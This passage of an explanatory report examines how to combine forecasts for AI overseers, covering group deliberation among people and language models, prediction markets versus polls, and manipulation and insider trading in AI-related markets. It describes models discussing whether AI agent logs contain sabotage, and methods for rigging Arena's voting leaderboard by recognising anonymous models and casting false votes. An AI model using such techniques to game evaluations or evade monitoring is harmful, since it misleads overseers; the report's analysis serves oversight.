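Here *s* is the standard deviation of the first estimates, *c* measures how unequal the shares are (their standard deviation divided by their average), and *r* is the correlation between people's shares and their first estimates. The mean doesn't move if everybody has the same influence (*c* is zero) or if influence is unrelated to what people believe (*r* is zero). It moves when people at one end of the range have more influence than those at the other. This makes the mean more accurate if the more influential people are nearer the truth, and usually less accurate if they are not.

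Suppose the true value is 100 and 19 of 20 people estimate 100. The other, Dan, is very confident and says 300. Without discussion, the mean is 110. With discussion, everyone who hears Dan moves halfway towards his figure, while he stays put. In a single group of 20, the other 19 move to 200 and the mean becomes 205. In the formula, *s* is 43.6, *c* is 2.18 and *r* is 1, which gives the 95-point rise in the mean.

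If the same people talk in four separate groups of five, Dan's group ends with a mean of 220 and the other three stay at 100. The average of the four groups is 130.

| Arrangement | Dan's share of the final answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody talks | 5% | 110 |
| One group of 20 | 52.5% | 205 |
| Four groups of 5 | 15% | 130 |

With four groups, Dan's share can't exceed 25%, however persuasive he is. The median of the four answers is still 100, and an organiser who sees one group at 220 and three at 100 knows which group to question. But separate groups also limit a confident person who is right. If the truth were 300, Dan's knowledge would stay in his own group and the median would not reflect it. Separation also doesn't help with shared errors. If each group had a member who had read the same misleading report as Dan, all four would answer 220.

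Whether talking makes a group more accurate therefore depends on whether the people who hold firm, like Dan, tend to be right, and people's confidence is an unreliable guide to that. In Zurich, confidence rose while the group's average barely improved. In the chat experiment, accuracy often improved with no rise in confidence, at least when the students were paid for their group's accuracy. Accurate people held firm when counting sweets, but confidence did not predict who held firm in Bolger and colleagues' forecasting experiment.

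Talking helps individuals more reliably than it helps groups. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 group answers from six earlier papers, including the Zurich and network experiments, and found that estimates converged in 90% of them. Individuals who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse. This was often true even when their group's average got worse, but not when that happened in a centralised network. Pilgrim and Becker couldn't measure each person's influence from the data, so their explanation of why some groups become less accurate remains largely theoretical.

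### Deliberation among language models

Researchers can copy a language model, control exactly what it reads and make it repeat a discussion, none of which is possible with people. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used these advantages to repeat the auditorium procedure with three small models from different developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). Each model answered alone, then discussed the question with the other two in messages of about seven words. In three of the four studies, each model then answered alone again.

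When the models estimated the number of disks in photographs of a jar, discussion reduced a group's typical error from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, compared with averaging its members' first answers. Showing the models each other's numbers without discussion also helped, but less. Discussion also brought modest gains in three other tasks: predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, spotting sabotage in an AI agent's activity logs, and forecasting 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The paper's most extreme significance levels come from comparing thousands of resampled crowds and are a poor guide to how far the result generalises. The item-by-item comparisons are more informative. Discussion improved the forecasts for 31 of the 44 football results and the ratings of 19 of the 25 logs that contained sabotage.

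The sabotage result matters most for overseers, but the gain was measured only on logs that contained sabotage, where any discussion that made the models more suspicious would have counted as an improvement. The models raised no false alarms on the 25 harmless logs before or after discussion, but those logs were so clearly harmless that they hardly tested whether discussion makes models too suspicious. Discussion might cause more false alarms where innocent behaviour looks odd.

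Three copies of the same model did not become more accurate by talking to each other, either on the jars or on the conference papers. But the mixed group was less accurate than the best single model in three of the four tasks. The best model was Gemini for the jars and the football and Claude for the papers, so an overseer who doesn't know in advance which model is best may still prefer the group.

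In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) reached a similar result with the larger models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Schneider and Schramm scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

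| Group | Information | Change in log loss after discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The one significant gain is small, raising the typical probability placed on the actual outcome from about 60.6% to 61.8%, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The experiment also couldn't show whether pooling information helps, because the extra information was of little use. Models that received all of it were not significantly more accurate than models that received none.

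*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* tests pooling more directly, with three copies of one model and 250 Polymarket questions. When every copy read the same documents and saw the others' probabilities and reasons, their disagreement fell by about three-quarters after one round. The group's Brier score was 0.182, slightly worse than the 0.178 from giving every question the same probability, the share of questions that resolved yes. When each copy had some documents that the others hadn't seen, and they exchanged reasons without probabilities, the score improved to 0.165. So copies can benefit from discussion if they have read different documents.

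Hiding the probabilities may have mattered as much as splitting the documents on the Polymarket questions, where copies that all read the same documents also scored 0.165 when they exchanged only reasons. On a second set of 231 questions, hiding the probabilities left the score at 0.243, whereas splitting the documents improved it to 0.221. An organiser of a human panel could easily try both measures, but these results don't establish that they would work on people.

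Models resemble people too little for that. They have no career to protect and no senior colleague in the room, and they may agree far more readily. After discussing the sabotage logs, the models privately repeated their group's rating in 417 of 447 cases (93%), whereas Graefe's students repeated their meeting's figure only 26% of the time. The coarse 0-to-10 scale explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it. People may also get more from an argument than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that panels of three or four people corrected their judgments through debate, while weaker models did not.

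## Markets against polls in the Good Judgment Project

Overseers of AI more often need forecasts about the coming months than estimates of known facts, such as the murder rates and tower heights that students guess in experiments lasting an hour at most. During those months, news will arrive and people will change their minds. Much of the best evidence on combining such forecasts comes from a 2011–2015 tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence services. Five university groups forecast about 500 world events, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The Good Judgment Project, the University of Pennsylvania's team, won.

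The project also ran experiments with its thousands of volunteers, randomly assigning newcomers either to trade in a prediction market or to answer a prediction poll on the same questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a given date. Volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree and completed about three hours of tests and training. Those who made 25 forecasts in a season earned a gift certificate of $150 to $250, regardless of their accuracy. Leaderboards ranked traders by play-money earnings and poll members by Brier score, and the project invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters the following season.

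The project's Brier scores add the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". They run from 0 to 2, double the scale used earlier, so always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

### Two ways to run a market

The project's first markets were continuous double auctions, which work like a stock exchange. Traders post offers to buy or sell, and a trade takes place when two offers match. Suppose the last price was 50% and Eve thinks the event is 60% likely. Her estimate can affect the price only if somebody is willing to sell to her.

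The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule to get round this. Traders deal with software that always quotes a price. If they hold *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, and each winning share pays $1, the software calculates

*C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))*

A trader pays the value of *C* after the trade minus its value before. The price of the next "yes" share is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. The operator chooses *b*, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price by a given amount.

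With *b* = 100 and no trades yet, *C* is 100 ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 50%. To raise the price to 60%, Eve must buy y shares so that e^(y/100) = 0.6/0.4, which gives y = 40.5. *C* rises to 91.6, so she pays $22.3, about 55 cents a share. If the event happens she makes $18.2, and if it doesn't she loses the $22.3. At her own estimate of 60%, her expected profit is about $2. Any further share would cost more than the 60 cents she thinks it is worth, so she does best to stop when the price matches her true belief.

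The operator pays for this service, but never more than *b* ln 2, however many people trade. If traders push the price almost to 100% and the event happens, the operator owes $1 on every "yes" share, which is $69.3 more in total than traders paid for the shares. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) points out that, because of this limit, a group costs no more to consult than an individual. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that the rule works as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a simple way of paying people for honest probabilities when there are very few.

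Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that the project randomly divided more than 1,300 forecasters between the two designs in its third season and compared the prices on 147 questions. Hanson's rule did significantly better, scoring 0.211 against the double auction's 0.245 (p = 0.024). The auction trailed most on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. That fits Hanson's reasoning, but traders picked their own questions, and the correlation between the number of traders and the gap in scores was only 0.17.

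### Turning a poll into one forecast

Poll members could change their forecasts whenever they liked. Some worked alone. Others belonged to teams that shared information but didn't have to agree. The project then combined the forecasts by formula:

1. It kept only the most recent ones (the latest 20%, for example), because older forecasts miss recent news.
2. It gave more weight to people with a good record and to those who updated often. In the fourth season, the most accurate member of the ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as a member of median accuracy.
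3. It pushed the average *p* away from 50%, a step known as extremizing, by replacing it with *p^a* / [*p^a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*].

The last step accounts for forecasters having different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each has a separate piece of evidence that brings them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces would say 84.5%, which is what the formula gives for *a* = 2. If both had read the same report, 70% would have been right and the formula would overshoot. Choosing *a* therefore means guessing how little of their evidence people share. The project estimated it from earlier seasons and used values between about 1.3 and 2.

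*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared polls with double-auction markets, using forecasts from more than 2,400 people on 261 events over two seasons. Market prices beat the plain average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But once the project applied its formula, team polls beat the markets, and their lead was largest at the start of long-running questions. Economic theory had led people to expect the opposite. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, says in Penn Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* that in theory markets should "always win".

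However, the polls had beaten the weaker of the two market designs. In the fourth season, when the markets used Hanson's rule, team polls were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer significant.

### Asking the traders what they think

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) removed one difference between the methods by using the same people for both. Each of 535 traders in a double auction had to state how likely they thought the event was before placing an order. The researchers then combined these stated beliefs on 113 yes-or-no questions, adding one step of the formula at a time.

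| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted mainly by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the extremized beliefs | 0.210 |

The beliefs were not significantly more accurate than the price (p = 0.15). The average of the two was (p = 0.004), and it was closer to the truth than the price on 85% of the questions. Traders evidently had information that the price did not fully reflect.

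They had also seen the price before they stated a belief, so the experiment can't show that asking would work as well without a market running. A new group also has no track records, so on these figures it would score around 0.249, worse than the market, though extremizing might reduce the gap.

Asking traders for their beliefs helped most when a question was far from resolution or when buyers' and sellers' offers were far apart. In the first half of the time a question was open, beliefs scored 0.232 and prices 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly more accurate, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues examined whether early prices were less accurate because traders don't want to tie up money for months or because early orders go unmatched, but their data supported neither explanation.

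### People or procedure

By the fourth season the project had enough superforecasters to fill a market and a poll of their own. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared all four groups on 136 questions.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with Hanson's rule | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |
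| Team poll, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |

Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters improved the score by 0.042 in the markets and 0.047 in the polls. Using polls instead of markets improved it by 0.012 to 0.017, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Even a plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat the full formula applied to three times as many ordinary forecasters. The superforecasters were better at telling which events would happen, but hardly better calibrated, if at all.

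Selection doesn't explain all of this. Superforecasters had at least one season of practice, and the project paid for them to attend workshops. Those in the polls also had other superforecasters as teammates. Teamwork can't explain all of the improvement, because superforecasters who traded alone improved the market by almost as much. The project did not assign superforecasters to markets or polls at random, so comparing their two groups gives weaker evidence than the same comparison for ordinary forecasters.

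Some of the procedure's apparent effect also comes from selecting people. A formula that gives one person 16 times as much weight as another is a less blunt form of selection than inviting only certain people. In Dana and colleagues' table, this weighting accounts for 0.032 of the 0.073 improvement over a plain average, while discarding old forecasts accounts for 0.034 and extremizing for 0.007. Markets also select people, since successful traders end up with more money to bet.

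The small lead of the superforecasters' poll may be partly due to extremizing, which the project applied to polls but not to market prices. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the superforecasters' market prices using a value of *a* taken from earlier data, the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156. Surprisingly, extremizing had not helped the double-auction prices that Dana and colleagues studied.

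Polls ranked ordinary forecasters more consistently than markets did. Their rankings in one season correlated with their rankings in the next at 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can determine a trader's results for the year. But traders who reached the top 2% did as well in later polls as people who had qualified through polls.

### What large real-money markets add

The project's traders used play money, and fewer than a hundred of them traded on a typical question. Kalshi, an American exchange, and Polymarket now handle billions of dollars a month combined, so they are a good test of whether real money and larger markets make prices more reliable.

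Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on the two exchanges up to the end of 2025. Le's measure of calibration is in effect the value of *a* that would bring prices into line with what happened (leaving aside any general lean towards "yes" or "no"). A value of 1 means that prices needed no correction. Above 1 they were too close to 50%, and below 1 they were too extreme. The figures for Kalshi vary a good deal:

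| Subject | Last hour | 1 to 2 days before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolved has corresponded to a probability of about 83%. These figures are much less precise than millions of trades would suggest, because many of the trades concern the same few events. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation across the detailed results is noise. The political pattern remains after accounting for that noise, and it also appears on Polymarket. None of the six categories covers AI, so there is no tested correction for prices on AI questions.

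Larger trades were not better informed. In Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts needed a correction of 1.74, while single-contract trades needed 1.19. On Polymarket, the correction did not differ reliably with trade size.

High trading volume doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In an article for the magazine Asterisk (2026), the head of an AI forecasting company selected the markets on both exchanges that might inform a decision, 5,703 of which had resolved. Higher volume went with greater accuracy only among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 questions averaged only $8,000 in trades. On one of them, traders put the chance that German cases would pass a certain level at 3%, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level. According to the article, existing AI markets are also too poor in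 quality to guide decisions, partly because some of them settle on which model users vote for.

In elections, prediction markets can be compared with a strong alternative, statistical models that turn opinion polls into probabilities. (Opinion polls ask people how they will vote, whereas prediction polls ask what will happen.) In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored the markets and the models on the last month of the 2024 American campaign, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. Their Brier scores use the 0-to-1 scale.

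| Contests in 2024 | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, seven battleground states | part of $48 million for all states | 0.182 | 0.230 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Markets gave Donald Trump a better chance of winning nationally than the models did, and he won, but that is only one event. The battleground states add little evidence because they tend to swing together. Markets and the model were almost equally accurate on the Senate races, and the model was much more accurate in the thinly traded House districts. Those contracts had been open for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf concede that they can't tell whether the markets did worse because of thin trading or a bad week.

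A *New York Times* analysis of the 2026 midterms, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than models for most of the race, then pulled ahead near election day as the polling went stale. Morris's *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026) reports that his model gave the Democrats a better chance of taking the Senate than Kalshi or Polymarket did on each of the last 95 days. Morris has an interest in promoting his model, and the Democrats' victory makes whoever was most confident of it look good, just as Trump's victory did for the markets two years earlier.

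Individual districts are a somewhat better test because there are so many. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket with forecaster Nate Silver's model on 415 House races, using probabilities from the day before the vote. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and the model 0.0285 (lower is better), a lead of about one and a half standard errors. In 289 of the districts their scores were practically identical. Most American seats are so safe that anyone could come close to the 98% success rate the exchanges claim for their favourites, which appears in R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). Lists of failures, like the one in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), also prove little, since a favourite at 80% should lose one time in five.

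The pattern over time matches that in the Good Judgment Project. Market prices do best near the end, when news comes quickly and traders react faster than anyone else, but have no clear advantage months ahead. Election traders also have plenty of public evidence to use. In *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026), several political scientists say that the markets largely reflect the opinion polls. Traders in a market on an obscure technical question don't have such a supply of evidence.

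### A specialised question and a few dozen people

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a developer's next model will pass a particular virology test by June, and about thirty people know enough to have a useful opinion. A prediction poll suits this case better than a double auction, because it gets an answer from everyone, while thirty people will seldom want to trade at the same moment. Thirty people can also be enough for a poll. When Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues cut the superforecasters' poll down to two teams (24 to 28 people), a plain average scored 0.176 on the project's scale. Each of the ten pairs of teams they tried beat the full formula applied to all 430 ordinary forecasters.

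But the project had picked those people out of thousands after scoring their forecasts on many resolved questions. Specialists in virology or AI testing rarely have such a record, and their credentials can't replace one. Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research by Tetlock in which education, experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy. An organiser could start a record by asking the group about twenty questions in the same field that resolve within weeks. The forecasters' weights should stay close to equal at first, because even a whole season's ranking correlated at only 0.38 with the next season's.

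Extremizing needs more caution here than it did in the tournament. Thirty specialists may well have read the same few papers and test reports, in which case their average already reflects most of what they know. Without past results from the same group, the organiser would do better to leave the average unadjusted.

If the overseer wants a running price, Hanson's rule makes a small market possible and caps the operator's loss. With *b* at $100, the operator could lose at most $1,386 on twenty questions. Choosing *b* is harder. At $100, Eve can move a new price by ten points for $22, whether she is correcting it or manipulating it. The Good Judgment Project's setting made prices much harder to move. A trader who spent the entire $10,000 starting balance on a new question could raise its price only from 50% to about 66%. With few traders, prices in a market like that may stay too close to 50%.

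The organiser can also combine the two methods with little extra effort. Dana and colleagues simulated collecting traders' stated beliefs for only the first 30 days of each question. Averaging those beliefs with the market price during that period, then using the price alone, improved the score from 0.227 to 0.218, about half the gain from collecting beliefs throughout. So thirty busy specialists could each give a probability at the start, when prices are least accurate, and afterwards trade only when they learn something new.

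## Manipulation and insider trading in prediction markets on AI

A market of thirty specialists might well include an employee of the developer. That person may trade on inside knowledge of the answer, or trade to make others believe a false one. Both kinds of trade move the price, and an overseer who sees only the price can't tell them apart. Markets on AI are likely to attract both, because the people who know most about a model usually have a stake in how others judge it.

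### Whether manipulators pay for their own correction

In 2009, Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea formalised economists' argument that a manipulator subsidises better-informed traders. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing a safety test, and a contract that pays $1 if it fails costs 30 cents. The developer wants the model to look safe, so it sells contracts until the price falls to 20 cents. Informed traders who buy at that price make an expected profit of 10 cents per contract, or $100 on 1,000 contracts, at the developer's expense. Traders who expect such profits have more reason to look for information, so the price could end up more accurate than if nobody had tried to manipulate it.

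Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory in 2006 by paying some traders a bonus based on the median price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that the other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them, and prices stayed accurate.

The argument only works if somebody knows the right price, or can find it out for less than the subsidy. A hundred dollars won't pay anyone to spend a week testing a model. A developer that expects to earn millions from a release can also afford to lose far more than $100 in the market. Other laboratory markets have done worse. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes a 2013 experiment in which manipulators made prices completely uninformative.

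### Five-point shocks in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the first large field experiment on prediction market manipulation. They used Manifold, a website where users traded in a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. In the first group they bought "yes" shares until the price had risen by five percentage points, in the second they bought "no" shares until it had fallen by five, and they left the third alone. They skipped any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move this far.

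These trades contained no information, so in an efficient market their effect should have disappeared. Instead, the gap between the raised and the lowered markets closed slowly:

| Time since the trades | Gap in average price (percentage points) | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Among the 771 markets that had not resolved by day 60, the gap was still 5.9 points.

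Prices recovered faster in busier markets. After a week, they had moved 33% of the way back in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. In markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where traders could look up an independent estimate, prices had moved 47% of the way back, compared with 23% in other markets. Both differences narrowly miss statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.056 and 0.096). Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign traders or Metaculus questions at random, so something else about those markets may explain the faster recovery. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, prices had moved only 37% of the way back after a week.

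The average market had 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi traded in it, so the results are quite a good guide to a specialised market on AI, though a poor one to a market on a presidential election. The shocks were also small enough to look plausible. A jump from 20% to 60% would probably attract more attention and more correction. On the other hand, Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market, whereas a determined manipulator could trade again whenever the price recovered.

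The effect persisted with real money. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders reversed much of this change, but prices in the raised markets stayed above those in the lowered ones throughout the measurement period of about a week.

An earlier experiment at racetracks found almost the opposite. The effect of random bets on horses vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that regular racegoers may broadly agree on what the odds should be, so they recognise a wrong price.

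### Why a false signal lasts

A trader who sees a price jump doesn't know who caused it. The buyer may be a manipulator, but may also have read something that nobody else has, so it is reasonable to move some way towards the new price. Rasooly and Rozzi describe this with a simple formula:

*new belief = λ × market price + (1 − λ) × old belief*

The learning rate *λ* runs from 0, for a trader who ignores the price, to 1, for a trader who adopts it as their own belief. If everyone believes that an event has a 50% chance, and a manipulator raises the price to 55%, traders with a learning rate of one-half will now believe the chance is 52.5%. They will sell at 55%, but they have no reason to sell below 52.5%. If they update their belief only once, half of the manipulator's price increase remains, although nobody has learned anything about the event.

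Prices can fail to recover fully from a shock even when traders learn nothing from them. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of eleven traders with widely differing beliefs and a learning rate of zero, and only about 40% of the shock disappeared. Caution and limited money restrict how much traders will bet against a wrong price. Adding traders brought in more money to correct it. With a learning rate of 1, the price did not recover at all, much as in an information cascade.

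In markets on AI developers' plans, outsiders probably give a lot of weight to price changes, because they have little evidence of their own and know that thousands of employees have a great deal. The more they suspect that employees are trading, the more seriously they should take an unexplained price jump, and the easier it becomes for a manipulator to pass for an employee.

Large traders can have the same effect. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated elections in which one rich trader had a biased view. The trader moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money and the size of their bias, and the distortion lasted longer when others followed the price or were slow to update. The simulated traders received a new, noisy reading of the truth in every round, which helped them correct the price. But traders betting on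 the result of a confidential safety test might get no reliable news for months.

Pushing a price that the public will hear about costs much more than $2. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) matched 173.7 million trades to news articles that quoted market odds. It divided the trading volume that usually accompanies a five-point move by the chance that the news would cite the market within a week. The result was between $0.7 million and $1 million for obscure and prominent markets alike, because markets that are cheap to move seldom make the news. This is a rough ratio, not a price at which anyone could buy coverage. Still, a developer or investor with billions at stake could afford that much, and the expense doesn't protect a regulator who follows a specialised market directly, since a manipulator doesn't need news coverage to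 reach them.

### Managers who suspect the price

Manipulation can also do harm by making people ignore good prices. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, eight students traded for two minutes, and four others, the managers, then voted on what to do. One of three states was true. Half the traders knew that one of the false states was false, and the other half knew that the second was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. The managers knew only what they could learn from the trades. Each manager gained £4 if they chose the policy that matched the true state, lost £4 if they chose a wrong policy, and gained £1 if they chose a safe option.

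In some rounds, two of the traders could earn £10 if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Without these manipulators, the contract on the true state had the highest price more than 90% of the time. With them, this fell to 75% if everyone knew about them, and to 68% if people knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulation.

Following the highest price would still have earned managers an average of £2 at 75% accuracy and about £1.44 at 68%, both more than the safe £1. But they often voted for the safe option or even against the price, and earned less than £1 on average. They also lost 37% of what they could have gained in rounds where they feared manipulators who weren't there, even though prices in those rounds were as reliable as ever.

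Manipulators made up a quarter of this market and stood to gain a lot, so 68% is not an estimate for markets in general. The managers' behaviour is more likely to recur in other markets. Choo and colleagues cite another experiment in which markets withstood manipulation better than group discussions did, but both participants and observers trusted the discussions more. Overseers who don't decide beforehand how far to rely on a market may discard its price whenever they dislike it.

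### Contracts that settle on users' votes

The manipulation described so far requires trading against other people and risking a loss. Tampering with the outcome is often more attractive because the manipulator also makes money on the contract. Among AI markets, the obvious target is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), because many contracts about which company has the "best AI model" are settled using its leaderboard.

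Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, explains how the leaderboard works. A user types a prompt, two randomly selected models answer it anonymously, and the user picks the better answer. Arena turns these choices into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win a share of votes equal to

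*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4%. At 10 points, voters barely prefer one model to the other, but a contract on first place still pays $1 on the leading model's company and nothing on the other.

A few hundred false votes can change such a small lead. A model that has won 10,140 of 20,000 votes (50.7%) against opponents that all have the same rating is five points ahead of them. Adding 300 false votes in its favour would raise its share to 51.4% and double its lead.

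An attacker trying to rig a voting-based leaderboard first has to recognise the anonymous models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, and could then vote for or against it consistently. In an offline copy of Arena without defences, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. The real site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users, and Huang and colleagues worked with its developers to add further checks. They estimate that these defences make an attack substantially more expensive, so a thousand votes is probably too low a figure for the live site.

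Developers can gain an advantage without casting false votes. Researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions complained in a 2025 paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions get scores that vary by chance around their true rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

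Arena answered that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the main point, since a company can test dozens of versions and release the one that scored highest. New votes after release should gradually remove the part of the score due to luck, but they won't remove an advantage from tailoring a model to Arena's voters. Some of the critics had a stake in the dispute because they had submitted their own models, which they disclosed in the paper. Private testing also matters for traders, because a company's staff can see how an unreleased model is doing with voters while everyone else has to guess.

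Even an honest vote measures which answer people like, sometimes for reasons other than quality. According to Willison, answers with bulleted lists and of a certain length tend to do better. A confident wrong answer can easily beat a correct one if the voter doesn't check. So a perfectly accurate market on Arena's top model would predict popularity, which hardly helps an overseer who wants to know what a model can do or how dangerous it is.

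### Settlement manipulation in 2026

The Paris weather sensor was a single suspected case. Dai and colleagues found much more systematic evidence of manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which pay $1 if Bitcoin ends the five minutes higher than it began. The price comes from large cryptocurrency exchanges, where anyone can trade. Someone who holds the contract can therefore buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting level and win the payout.

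After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest of these exchanges, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each period. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when a small price move is most likely to decide the outcome. Contracts that traders had priced at 90% or more normally lost 1% of the time, but they lost 34% of the time when an unusually heavy burst of last-second trading went against them.

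Some of that trading may have been genuine. Only about a quarter of the last-second price movement in close contests reversed within ten seconds, and a heavy burst of honest trading can also overturn a favourite. More convincing evidence of manipulation is that the spike in trading largely disappeared after Polymarket began settling on an average price in August 2026. The average was soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. If traders had just been reacting to news about Bitcoin, the new rule should have made little difference.

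Dai and colleagues also estimated who profited. They identified 821 accounts that together gained $8.2 million over two months in the periods that looked manipulated. A similar group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the rule change and only $8,000 in the 79 days after it. This drop adds less evidence than the trading data because Dai and colleagues selected the accounts for their profits, and if some had merely been lucky, their profits would have fallen even without the rule change.

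An organiser of a market on AI could use the same remedy and settle on several readings instead of one. This works well against a brief disturbance, such as a faulty sensor or a single odd test result, but less well against false votes on a leaderboard, which keep counting until somebody finds and removes them. A safer contract might settle on a test that an independent evaluator runs under conditions fixed in advance, with no trader or developer able to affect the score. American law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but the Bitcoin contracts show that exchanges can discover a weakness after people have lost money.

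### Employees who bet on what they know

In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. In May, US authorities arrested a Google security engineer who had allegedly made over $1.2 million on Polymarket. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that his bets were about what people were searching for on Google, not about AI, and that they allegedly included one on who would be the most-searched person of 2025.

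The engineer faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which extracts a Wired article, reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. They didn't flatly deny that he had used internal information. They argued that his bets were ordinary gambling and not "swaps", the financial contracts that federal commodities law covers. They also argued that the United States had no authority over a foreigner in Zurich who used a platform closed to Americans, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

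American courts have not settled whether such contracts are swaps. Prosecutors rely on a definition that covers payments depending on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read broadly, this definition covers almost anything. The engineer's lawyers say it would make a charity raffle a swap. In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that one platform's sports contracts were not swaps, according to *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026).

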